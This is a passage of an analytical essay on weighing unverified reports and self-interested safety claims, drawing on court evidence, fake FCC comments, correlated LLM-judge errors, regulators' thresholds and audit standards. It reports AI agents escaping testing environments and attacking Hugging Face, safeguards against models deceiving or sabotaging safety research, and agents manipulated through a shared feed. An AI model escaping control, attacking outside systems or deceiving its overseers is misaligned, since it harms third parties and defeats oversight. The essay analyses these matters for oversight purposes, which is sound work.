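The International Court of Justice was more cautious six years later, in its 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*. Nicaragua had accused the United States of using force against it and intervening in its affairs. Some of the alleged conduct was secret, and the United States had withdrawn from the proceedings. The judges held that press articles could help corroborate a fact but could not prove it. As in the Tehran case, they still gave some weight to facts that were public knowledge. But they warned that widespread reports may come from a single source, and would then have "no greater value as evidence than the original source".

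That is correct for pure copies but slightly too strict for newspapers that check a story before repeating it, because checking makes a false story less likely to spread.

The judges gave little weight to hearsay. Ministers on the two sides contradicted each other about some facts, so the judges looked for statements that went against a minister's own side or that nobody disputed. This gave them something close to the agreement between opponents that had made the Tehran evidence convincing. The judgment doesn't explain how to find a hidden common source, however.

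### The net neutrality comments

The US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments before it repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017. Those rules had required internet providers to treat all communications equally. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel 2021).

Broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments. The campaign hired marketing firms to sign up supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all the firms made up the responses, according to the Attorney General's report as quoted by Common Dreams (2021). The investigation found fake comments on both sides and no evidence that the internet providers knew directly of the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). One college student in California apparently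 submitted about 7.7 million fake comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

Each comment in effect reported that a particular person held an opinion. The student's 7.7 million comments were evidence of at most one person's opinion, and the 8.5 million that the marketing firms invented were not evidence of anyone's opinion. The total number of comments therefore could not measure support for either side, though the fraud doesn't show that support was low.

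Similar wording would have been a poor way to find the fakes, because the marketing firms might well have submitted the same prepared text for thousands of real supporters if they had done their job honestly. Asking the supposed authors is a better test. In November 2017, the Attorney General's office published a website where people could search the comments for their own names and report misuse (Pullen, 2017). Not every supposed author could answer. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* quotes the case of Kenneth Langsam, whose name appeared on a comment seven years after he died.

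A website like this can't measure how many comments are fake, because most people will never search for their names. It also can't expose comments from invented people, since there is nobody to complain. An agency could contact a random sample of the supposed authors. If it reached 500 and 400 of them denied writing the comment, it could estimate that 80% were fake, plus or minus about 4 percentage points. Names it couldn't trace would need a separate count, because they might belong to invented people or to real people who had moved.

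### Reports that AI writes or judges

Someone flooding a consultation could now have a language model word every comment differently, so varied wording is weaker evidence of separate authors than it used to be. Shared wording is also harder to interpret, because two honest complainants may have asked the same chatbot to edit their letters.

Monitors may also use language models to judge reports, and several models that agree can look like several independent reviewers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people answering independently would probably exceed 33%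 too. But models from the same developer shared more errors, which suggests that similar training matters. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers, so using better models may not make the reviews more independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this kind of overlap into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. For k models, the formula is

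effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 votes. Human judges also shared errors, but less often, and the corresponding figures for them were 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three sets of questions.

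All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Kohli calculates that they would have been right on 99.99% if their errors had been independent. A monitor who assumed independence would put the odds that a unanimous verdict was right at about 10,000 to 1, when the actual odds were 10 to 1. Kohli defined the right answer as the one that most of 100 people chose, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable minority readings.

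Other studies also find that models share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten models were worth about 3.5 independent judges, and reports that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct models were often outvoted. A majority vote got only 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

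*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by older models from three developers on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the models' correlation may come from the events, since a surprising outcome makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction. The human range comes from earlier research, so the gap may also partly reflect different questions.

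Agreement between models can still be strong evidence in some subjects. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on none of 530 maths problems and on 6 of 198 difficult science questions. Only four of the six were genuine shared errors, and each came from a convention or shortcut that all the models used. The science rate of about 3% is similar to Kohli's, where nine models were unanimously wrong on about 29 of 1,000 items. In maths, mistakes may lead to many different answers, so models that make separate mistakes will rarely agree. Judging whether a complaint is credible is probably more like Kohli's task, because there are few possible verdicts and the models could easily share a bias.

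Reports from several copies of one model amount to little more than one report, because the copies have learned the same false things. Suppose a model gets 10 questions in 100 wrong, 8 because it learned something false and 2 through random slips. Running it again may catch the 2 slips, but every copy will make the other 8 mistakes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in a small sample of trivia questions. A DeepSeek model made nine errors, and for four of them, three further answers from the same model all supported the original mistake. The same was true of two of the eight errors made by a Sonnet model.

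Checks at several points in one chain of reasoning are even less independent than repeated runs of the model from the start. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that these checks share most of their reasoning, so agreement between them shows only that the answer has not changed.

Even models with quite different training can lose their independence if they read the same file. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested groups of AI agents that shared a feed of information. The groups accepted a rumour more than 50% of the time, whether the agents voted or a judge model with access to the original material decided. The paper suggests that systems record which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent added. A monitor could then trace an AI's conclusion as they would a witness's account,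 and see whether five summaries rest on one complaint.

### When a real event makes reports alike

A monitor that looks for copying can also make the opposite mistake of treating every similarity as collusion. People who experience the same event should describe it in similar ways. Many of the early RotaShield reports were alike because the vaccine was causing the injury. Kim and colleagues counted only shared errors because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right.

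A monitor should look for similarities that the event itself wouldn't explain. Suppose four advisers all remember the director saying, "Nobody goes home until the dates match." If the director did say it, that would explain why all four remember it. It would be more suspicious if all four described the meeting room as it looked after a later refurbishment, or if their accounts matched in every trivial detail. The refugees Herlihy and colleagues interviewed often gave accounts that differed from their own earlier ones, so separate honest witnesses should differ too. But an investigator who wrote all four statements may have smoothed out the differences.

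Contact between the advisers is also weak evidence of collusion by itself. Coworkers often discover that they have had the same experience, and may complain only once they know they are not alone. If two advisers discussed the meeting before they wrote to the regulator, their agreement about what the director said should count for less. But if each also altered her own clients' files, each can still report those changes from firsthand knowledge.

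A story can be true even if some reports of it were copied. If the regulator finds that four of five letters were copied from the fifth, it should give the copies no weight but keep investigating the original, which still counts as evidence. The original loses its weight too if the investigation shows that somebody invented the whole set, as the marketing firms did with their comments to the FCC.

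## What a monitor may do on an unverified report

After reading the anonymous letter about the director, the regulator thought there was a 31% chance that he had told advisers to push older clients towards the most expensive product. The regulator must now choose whether to file the letter, question the firm, send inspectors or name the director in public. Each step needs a different degree of confidence, because a mistaken accusation does much more damage than a wasted inspection.

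### The threshold for acting

A monitor can go wrong by acting on a false claim or by failing to act on a true one. Let W be the cost of acting wrongly, meaning how much worse things are if the claim is false and the monitor acts than if it does nothing. Let F be the cost of failing to act, meaning how much worse things are if the claim is true and the monitor does nothing than if it acts. If the claim has a probability of p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × F. The monitor should act when doing nothing would cost more:

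p × F > (1 − p) × W

Dividing both sides by F and by (1 − p) gives

p ÷ (1 − p) > W ÷ F

The monitor should act when the odds that the claim is true exceed the harm from acting on a false claim divided by the harm from failing to act on a true one.

Suppose an inspection costs 1 and a missed hazard costs 50. If the claim is false, an inspection wastes 1. If it is true, doing nothing loses 50 but saves the 1 for the inspection, so F is 49. An inspection is justified if the odds that the claim is true exceed 1 to 49, a probability of 2%. This assumes inspectors would always find the hazard in time. If they would find it only half the time, the threshold would be 4%.

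If a false public accusation does nine times as much harm as withholding a true one, a monitor should accuse only when the odds that the report is true exceed 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

Dividing the threshold odds by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio that a report needs before the monitor can act on it:

| Action | Threshold | Ratio needed from a prior of 10% | Ratio needed from a prior of 1% |
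|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 2% | None | 2 |
| Accuse in public | 90% | 81 | 891 |

The letter, with its ratio of 4, is enough for an inspection from either prior and nowhere near enough for an accusation.

With a prior of 10%, the regulator could justify an inspection even without the letter. But no regulator has enough inspectors to visit every firm with a 2% chance of wrongdoing, so inspecting one firm means not inspecting another. Inspecting a typical firm would prevent an expected loss of 5 (10% of 50), compared with about 15 at the firm in the letter, so the letter's main effect is to move that firm up the queue.

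The rule can give absurd results if the monitor compares each action only with doing nothing. Suppose a hazard would cause a loss of 10,000, and a public accusation would prevent it but cause a loss of 9 if wrong. The accusation would seem justified at a probability below 0.1%. But an inspection would usually prevent the same harm without ruining anyone's reputation, so F should be the loss compared with the best alternative. A public step on weak evidence makes more sense when nothing quieter would work in time, as when CDC recommended postponing RotaShield.

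Many institutions set their thresholds in advance as standards of proof, the degrees of confidence they require before making a finding. In an English or American civil case, the claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, which is the rule's threshold when W and F are equal. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that would make convicting an innocent person ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one and put the threshold at 10 to 1, or 91%. Courts generally avoid giving a number, though, and many judges would think 91% too low.

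A fixed standard is cruder than a calculation for each case, but it is harder to abuse. An official who already wants to accuse someone can easily convince themselves that F is enormous.

### Human rights investigators

The UN Human Rights Council appoints commissions of inquiry to investigate abuses, often in countries that refuse to admit them. Most make findings when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that something happened. The commission on North Korea, which reported in 2014, took this to require a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe that it happened. The standard is lower than a criminal court's and has no official numerical threshold.

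An investigator can follow up a single account as a lead, but normally looks for firsthand witnesses and for other testimony, satellite images or medical records that independently corroborate the account before making a finding. The details vary between commissions. Some also quote one credible witness to illustrate a pattern that other evidence has established.

North Korea refused to let the UN's commission of inquiry in. More than 80 witnesses and experts testified at public hearings, and the commission interviewed about 240 others in confidence. It found that the state had committed crimes against humanity. In January 2015 one of the best-known witnesses, Shin Dong-hyuk, admitted that parts of his story of life in the prison camps were wrong, and the North Korean government demanded that the UN drop the matter. The commission's chair, Michael Kirby, replied that Shin was only one witness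 among many. That was a good defense of the findings about the camp system, which many other people had described, but it would not have supported a finding about what guards did to Shin himself.

Commissions are more cautious about naming individuals. The UN's commission on Darfur, which reported in 2005, publicly held the Sudanese government and allied militias responsible for grave crimes. It also identified 51 suspects, but gave their names to the Secretary-General in a sealed file. It explained that the suspects had a right to due process, that it had no powers to prosecute, and that witnesses needed protection. Investigators with those powers could then use the names as leads.

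### Nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It can use information from other governments, satellite images and published sources to decide what to ask a state about. Many states have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets the agency request access to a site to resolve a question or an inconsistency.

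Two tips, one about Iraq and one about Iran, show why the International Atomic Energy Agency treats unverified reports as leads to check. Shortly before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States gave the agency documents that appeared to record an Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger. The agency compared them with other material and told the Security Council that they were not authentic. In September 2018, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly accused Iran of keeping nuclear material at a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared.

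Both tips came from governments hostile to the accused state, so neither deserved much trust on its own. They were still worth checking, because the effort was small compared with the harm of missing a weapons programme. Once the inspectors had found uranium at Turquzabad, they no longer needed to rely on Netanyahu's word. The agency kept asking about this and other sites for years, and its Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in June 2025.

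The agency has sometimes gone further on the basis of information from others. In a 2011 report, it described Iranian work relevant to a nuclear explosive, using material from more than ten governments as well as its own inquiries. It called the information "overall, credible" but did not claim to have verified every part of it. Iran called the allegations fabricated.

| | Human rights commissions | IAEA |
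|---|---|---|
| Lead | An account worth following up, even from one person | Information from governments, images and published sources |
| Finding | Reasonable grounds to believe, with support from other material | Mainly the agency's own samples, measurements and checks of records; the Board decides whether there is a breach |
| Attribution | Groups in public, individuals often in a confidential list | The state, which must account for the nuclear material on its territory |

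The IAEA can hold a state responsible for a breach without finding out who moved the uranium, because the state has agreed to account for it. A human rights commission that wants to blame a commander needs evidence of what that person ordered or knew. That claim is separate from whether the abuse happened, and has its own probability.

### Complaints about AI developers in Europe

The EU's AI Act sets different thresholds for questions, corrective measures and fines. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, has opened a public complaint tool, a channel for downstream providers and a whistleblower tool, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*.

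Article 89 of the Act lets downstream providers, companies that build products on another company's model, complain that the model's developer has broken the rules. They must give a contact for the developer, describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why they think the developer infringed them, but they don't have to prove the infringement. They must also identify themselves to the European Commission, which promises confidentiality and tells them if the matter is outside its remit.

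The Scientific Panel is a body of independent experts that the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must give a contact for the developer, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu.

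According to Pingen, employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies are among those who can use the anonymous whistleblower tool in any official EU language. Their legal protection began only in August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. Anyone who used the tool in its first eight months risked retaliation without that protection.

After receiving any of these reports, the Commission can ask the developer for documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. It can ask the developer to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can fine the developer only if it finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission therefore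 needs more evidence for actions that would do more damage if mistaken, which is consistent with the threshold rule.

These enforcement powers also date from August 2026, so it is too early to tell how readily the Commission will use them.

### California's SB 53 and The Midas Project

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a different AI safety bill, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

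The law provides two main reporting routes. Developers and members of the public can report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They give the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Employees who work on the risk of such incidents can go to the attorney general or a federal authority. The law protects them from retaliation if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer has broken it, or that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who turns out to be wrong can therefore still be protected.

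Neither route requires the state to verify a report before asking the developer about it. California will publish its first anonymised summaries of the reports in 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many the state has received or what officials did with them.

A complaint that a developer broke its own framework is a matter for the attorney general. It doesn't fit the incident form well, because there may have been no incident. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, publicly made such an allegation in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had just released. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project claimed that this rating triggered a requirement for safeguards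 against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have implemented them.

OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said the model's safety report had clarified it. OpenAI's tests and experts had found no such autonomy, although the company had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led rankings for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, also disputed that the wording was ambiguous.

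Both sides accepted that OpenAI had classed the model as high risk, but OpenAI argued that the model didn't need the extra safeguards. Because the classification is undisputed and the regulator can read the framework for itself, the Midas Project's reliability matters much less than the anonymous letter writer's. OpenAI's statement that it was "confident" in its compliance is weak evidence, like any routine denial. Its explanation about autonomy is more useful because an investigator can ask for the tests.

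OpenAI also treated two uncertain claims about this model differently. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* reports that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the high threshold for cybersecurity, but applied the cybersecurity safeguards anyway. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, yet it did not apply the other safeguards. The threshold rule could support both decisions if those other safeguards were much more expensive or would prevent much less harm. But OpenAI defended its decision by citing the framework's wording and its test results, not either of these reasons.

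The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. This answer protects a company that may have done nothing wrong, but it also means that nobody outside the office can tell whether it is investigating.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three more breaches. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the requirements of SB 53. In it, OpenAI committed to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk. Forlini found no such tiers in OpenAI's published safety reports for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the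 Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations.

Anyone can check that the tiers are missing from those reports, but their absence doesn't show that OpenAI never assigned them. A regulator could ask for the assessments. To justify a penalty under SB 53, which can reach $1 million per violation, the state would need to establish both what OpenAI did and what the framework required, while sending a letter requires establishing much less.

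### From a letter to a lawsuit

State officials took several of these steps after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. In a 4 August letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states cited press reports and Hugging Face's interim account of the attack. California served a subpoena in September and sued on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

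The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges its facts "based on information and belief". This phrase lets a party plead what it believes without firsthand knowledge, so the state isn't claiming to have verified everything in the lawsuit. The threshold for suing is lower than for winning because a court will hear the other side before it decides. But a lawsuit is a public accusation, and it can damage a defendant that later wins.

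OpenAI told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. The suit followed an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, so it doesn't settle whether the Midas Project was right about SB 53. No court had ruled on the state's claims when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

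### Harm to the accused and to sources

If a monitor inspects whenever a claim has at least a 2% chance of being true, 49 out of 50 inspections of claims that just meet that threshold will find nothing. The monitor may underestimate the cost of these inspections by counting only its own time. If each one also costs the firm 4 in disruption and legal fees, the total cost rises from 1 to 5 and the threshold from 2% to 10%. A low threshold also lets rivals harass each other with complaints, and as more of them do so, complaints become weaker evidence.

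Correcting the estimate of losses doesn't fully answer the objection. The rule adds up everybody's losses, but an innocent firm may fairly ask why it should bear a loss for the public's safety. That is a good reason to keep early steps confidential, let the accused respond before any finding, and set a fixed standard for punishment that a monitor can't lower merely because the possible harm is large. It doesn't justify refusing to inspect, because a short, quiet inspection can also clear an innocent firm.

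Sources can be harmed even when the monitor treats the accused fairly. If only six people attended the director's meeting, a question about it may let the firm guess who wrote the letter. Suppose exposing the writer counts as a loss of 10, whether the letter is true or an honest mistake. An inspection that exposes the writer then carries a total loss of 11, and the threshold rises from 2% to 22%. The regulator could still inspect, since 31% is above the threshold, but it would do better to request all the firm's sales records as part of a routine review, which might bring the threshold back close to 2%.

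Under their "do no harm" principle, UN investigators may leave out a useful account if publishing it would endanger the witness. This can conflict with fairness, because accused people need enough detail to answer a charge. They usually need to know what they are accused of doing, and when, more than who reported it. If those details alone would identify the source, the monitor may have to find other evidence or leave the allegation out.

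### Too many reports, or an excuse to ignore them

A channel that accepts weak reports may receive more than it can handle. Suppose a regulator has 130 letters, 40 of them well founded, and enough staff for 50 inspections. If it chose letters at random, it would find about 15 real cases. If someone then sent 870 invented letters that looked just like the rest, it would find only about 2. Each letter's 4% chance of being true would still be above the 2% threshold, but the regulator couldn't follow up all 1,000.

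Requiring reasons, as Article 89 does, will discourage some careless complaints. It will do less to stop invented ones now that a language model can produce a plausible page of reasons in seconds. Details that staff can check quickly, such as a document number or the date of a meeting, are more useful for sorting complaints. A monitor that accepts only complaints with documents will have a shorter queue, but it will also exclude people whose employers restrict access to the documents.

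Monitors can also use the demand for evidence as an excuse for not acting. A body that won't inspect until it has verified a report usually can't verify it, because it would need an inspection to do so. Monitors have an incentive to make this mistake, because a wrongly accused firm complains loudly, while the victims of a hazard that nobody investigated may never learn that the regulator had a warning. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their testing environment in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. If that is true, OpenAI could have investigated those signs, which would have been a far smaller burden than the attack that followed.

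Officials who decline to act should therefore record which action they considered, how probable they thought the claim was, and what further evidence would change their decision. Writing only "unverified" is not sufficient, because a reader can't tell whether they ruled out a public accusation or a phone call. A regulator that has asked no questions about a claim it considers 31% likely should be able to explain why even asking a question was not justified.

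### How to label what nobody has checked

A monitor that publishes its findings has to tell readers which parts it verified. Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He then called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which a reader could easily take to mean 80 hacks of outside companies. IBTimes UK added that OpenAI had reported these cases itself and that they were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

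Experiments suggest that readers notice labels but often don't adjust as much as they should. *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (Wegner et al., 1981) found that a headline asking whether someone had done wrong left students with almost as bad an impression of that person as one asserting it. A monitor that publishes "Did the director mislead clients?" may therefore harm him nearly as much as an accusation would, even if the text below explains that nobody knows.

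Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, tested labels on false news headlines. Readers found the headlines less believable when labeled "Disputed" and even less believable when labeled "Rated false", but the effects were modest. The difference is reasonable, since a dispute is weaker evidence against a claim than a fact-checker's verdict. It also suggests that readers respond to a label's wording, so a vague label informs them less than it could.

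Labelling some claims as unverified can also lead readers to trust the unlabelled ones too much. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made readers more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. Labelling some of the true headlines as verified removed this effect. Clayton and colleagues didn't find that specific labels changed belief in unlabelled headlines, so the risk may depend on the setting. A monitor can guard against it with little effort by stating the basis of every important claim, including the ones it verified.

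*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that expressing uncertainty as a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement reduced it more. This result bears on some officials' worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public distrust everything they publish. The studies tested the general public on news and statistics. Lawyers and policy staff may read an official finding more carefully, though many people will see only the headline of a news story about it.

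It is safest to mark a claim as unverified in the sentence that states it, because journalists and search engines often quote a sentence without its footnotes. "A director told advisers to mislead older clients (unverified)" still reads as an accusation. The regulator could instead write: "An anonymous sender alleged that a director told advisers to push older clients towards expensive products. We could not question the sender, the firm denies the allegation, and we have made no finding." The regulator should leave out the director's name if it would add nothing to that account.

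## Safety claims from a party with an interest in being believed

An AI developer that tells an evaluator its new model is safe usually has customers and investors waiting for the launch. It might well say the same thing if the model had a serious flaw.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer knows of a flaw, and asks the developer whether it does. Developers who know of a flaw admit it 10% of the time and otherwise say there is none. Among developers who know of no flaw, one in a thousand reports one by mistake, and the rest say there is none.

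| Answer | Chance if there is a known flaw | Chance if there is not | Likelihood ratio for what the answer claims | Probability that the answer is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no serious flaw" | 90% | 99.9% | 1.11 | 82%, up from 80% |
| "There is a serious flaw" | 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 96%, up from 20% |

A developer's unverified claim that its system is safe is almost worthless as evidence, because the developer has a reason to make it even if it is false. An admission that the system has a safety problem is nearly conclusive, since a developer has little reason to make one unless it is true. US federal courts use the same reasoning to admit some second-hand statements they would otherwise exclude. If the original speaker is unavailable, a court may hear a statement so damaging to that speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

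An admission deserves less weight if it also benefits the speaker. A developer that warns that its model is dangerously good at hacking is also advertising the model's capability. Suppose developers with a flaw are 100 times as likely to report one as developers without a flaw. If 5% of developers without a flaw exaggerated for publicity, that ratio would fall to 2. A developer might also admit a small problem in the hope that the evaluator will stop looking for a big one.

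### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, the listener can't check it, and the speaker faces no penalty for lying. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative, but becomes less precise as the interests of the speaker and listener diverge.

Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the developer knows the figure. The regulator wants to set safeguards exactly as strict as the risk requires. The developer wants them 10 points lower, because safeguards are expensive. If the regulator believed the reported number, a developer with a risk of 60 would report 50. The regulator would learn to add 10, the developer would then report 40, and soon the regulator could no longer infer the risk from the reports.

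The two can still communicate if the developer says only "low" or "high", and the regulator takes "low" to mean a risk of up to 70. The regulator then sets safeguards at the middle of the reported range, 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". A developer with a risk of 75 would like safeguards of 65, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it honestly says "high". A developer with a risk of 60 would like 50, so it says "low". At a risk of exactly 70, the developer wants 60, which is equally far from both.

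With a gap of 10 points, Crawford and Sobel's result allows nothing more precise than these two words. If the gap reaches 25 points, the regulator learns nothing from the developer's words. Communication can fail even with a small gap, because a developer has no reason to choose its words carefully if the regulator ignores them.

A report of "low" raises the probability that the risk is below 50 from 50% to only 71%, while a report of "high" rules that out, so the unwelcome message is again the stronger evidence. Real regulators are usually worse off than the one in the example, because they don't know how far the developer's interests differ from theirs, and the developer may not know the risk.

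### What makes an assurance worth more

An assurance is better evidence when developers with something to hide are less likely to give it. If only 30% of developers who knew of a flaw denied it, instead of 90%, a denial would have a likelihood ratio of 3.3 instead of 1.11, and the evaluator could be 93% confident that the developer knew of no flaw.

Specific details make a safety claim more credible because they make it easier to disprove if it is false. "On 3 March we ran 400 trials on the version we are releasing, and the model completed the attack in 12" could conflict with a log, a colleague's memory or a repeat of the test, whereas "We take safety seriously" is hard to disprove. As with a complaint, details add credibility only if somebody might check them.

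A company that cares only about money will lie if it gains more than it expects to lose:

gain from the lie > chance of being caught × loss if caught

Suppose a false assurance lets a developer launch on time and earn an extra $20 million. With a 25% chance of being caught and a fine of $1 million, the expected loss is $250,000, so lying is profitable, and it would be even if the developer were certain to be caught. A loss of $100 million would deter the lie if the chance of being caught were 25%, but not if it were 10%. The loss includes customers and permits as well as fines, so a small fine can still matter if it leads to a bigger loss.

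It also helps if a named person is accountable for the statement. A company cannot be imprisoned, but under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an executive who wilfully certifies false financial reports can go to prison for up to 20 years. Someone who has to sign also has a reason to ask colleagues whether the statement is correct, which may prevent honest mistakes like the miscommunication behind Anthropic's first answer to METR. But the signatory has to be able to find out. A signature would not have revealed the later training fault at Anthropic, because nobody there had noticed it.

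### The rule in financial audit

Every financial audit involves claims from an interested party, because the managers who prepare a company's accounts want the auditor to approve them. Many countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes. ISA 580 covers written representations, the formal statements managers sign for the auditor.

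Under the UK Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009), representations are necessary but "do not provide sufficient appropriate audit evidence on their own". Receiving a reliable representation doesn't let the auditor do less checking elsewhere. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, uses the same wording in its later edition, *ISA (Ireland) 580* (2018).

The standard requires written statements from managers, even though they can't settle anything, because only managers can confirm some things, such as whether they have given the auditor all the relevant information. An auditor can examine every document provided without learning that another one exists. A written request may also prompt managers to think harder about their answer than an oral one would, and a signed statement that nothing is missing makes it harder for a manager to claim later that nobody asked.

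If a managers' representation conflicts with other evidence, the auditor must try to resolve the conflict. If that fails, the auditor must reconsider the managers' competence and integrity, and therefore how far to trust everything else they have said. An auditor who seriously doubts their integrity, or can't get the main representations, must decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

The FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), which covers audit evidence more generally, ranks evidence partly by its source. The first two columns of the table below summarise its generalisations, and the third gives a possible equivalent for AI.

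| More reliable | Less reliable | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sources outside the company | Sources inside it | A cloud provider's record of computing sold, compared with the developer's own figure |
| Internal records with effective controls | Internal records without them | Training logs that staff can't edit, compared with a shared spreadsheet |
| Evidence the auditor obtains directly | Evidence obtained indirectly, for example by asking | A test the evaluator runs, compared with a result the developer describes |
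| Documents | Oral statements | Minutes of a safety meeting, compared with a later recollection of it |
| Originals | Copies | Complete transcripts, compared with excerpts |

The standard notes important exceptions to these generalisations. For example, an independent source may know too little to be reliable. The standard also says that asking managers may produce evidence that the accounts are wrong, but ordinarily can't by itself provide enough evidence that they are right. This asymmetry is much the same as the one between admissions and reassurances.

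The IAASB is revising ISA 500. The draft would require auditors to evaluate the reliability of information, rather than "consider" it as they must now, according to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB. Relevant attributes include accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The IAASB also proposes to delete a phrase about "accepting records and documents as genuine" from a related standard, though auditors still wouldn't have to consider the authenticity of every document. The consultation runs until 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027.

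### How far the rule works for AI

AI evaluators could easily copy much of ISA 580. They can refuse to base a conclusion on the developer's word alone, and can ask for a signed letter saying the developer has disclosed everything relevant. Auditors have these letters dated as close as possible to their own report. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, so AI evaluators have even more reason to do this and to name the exact model version.

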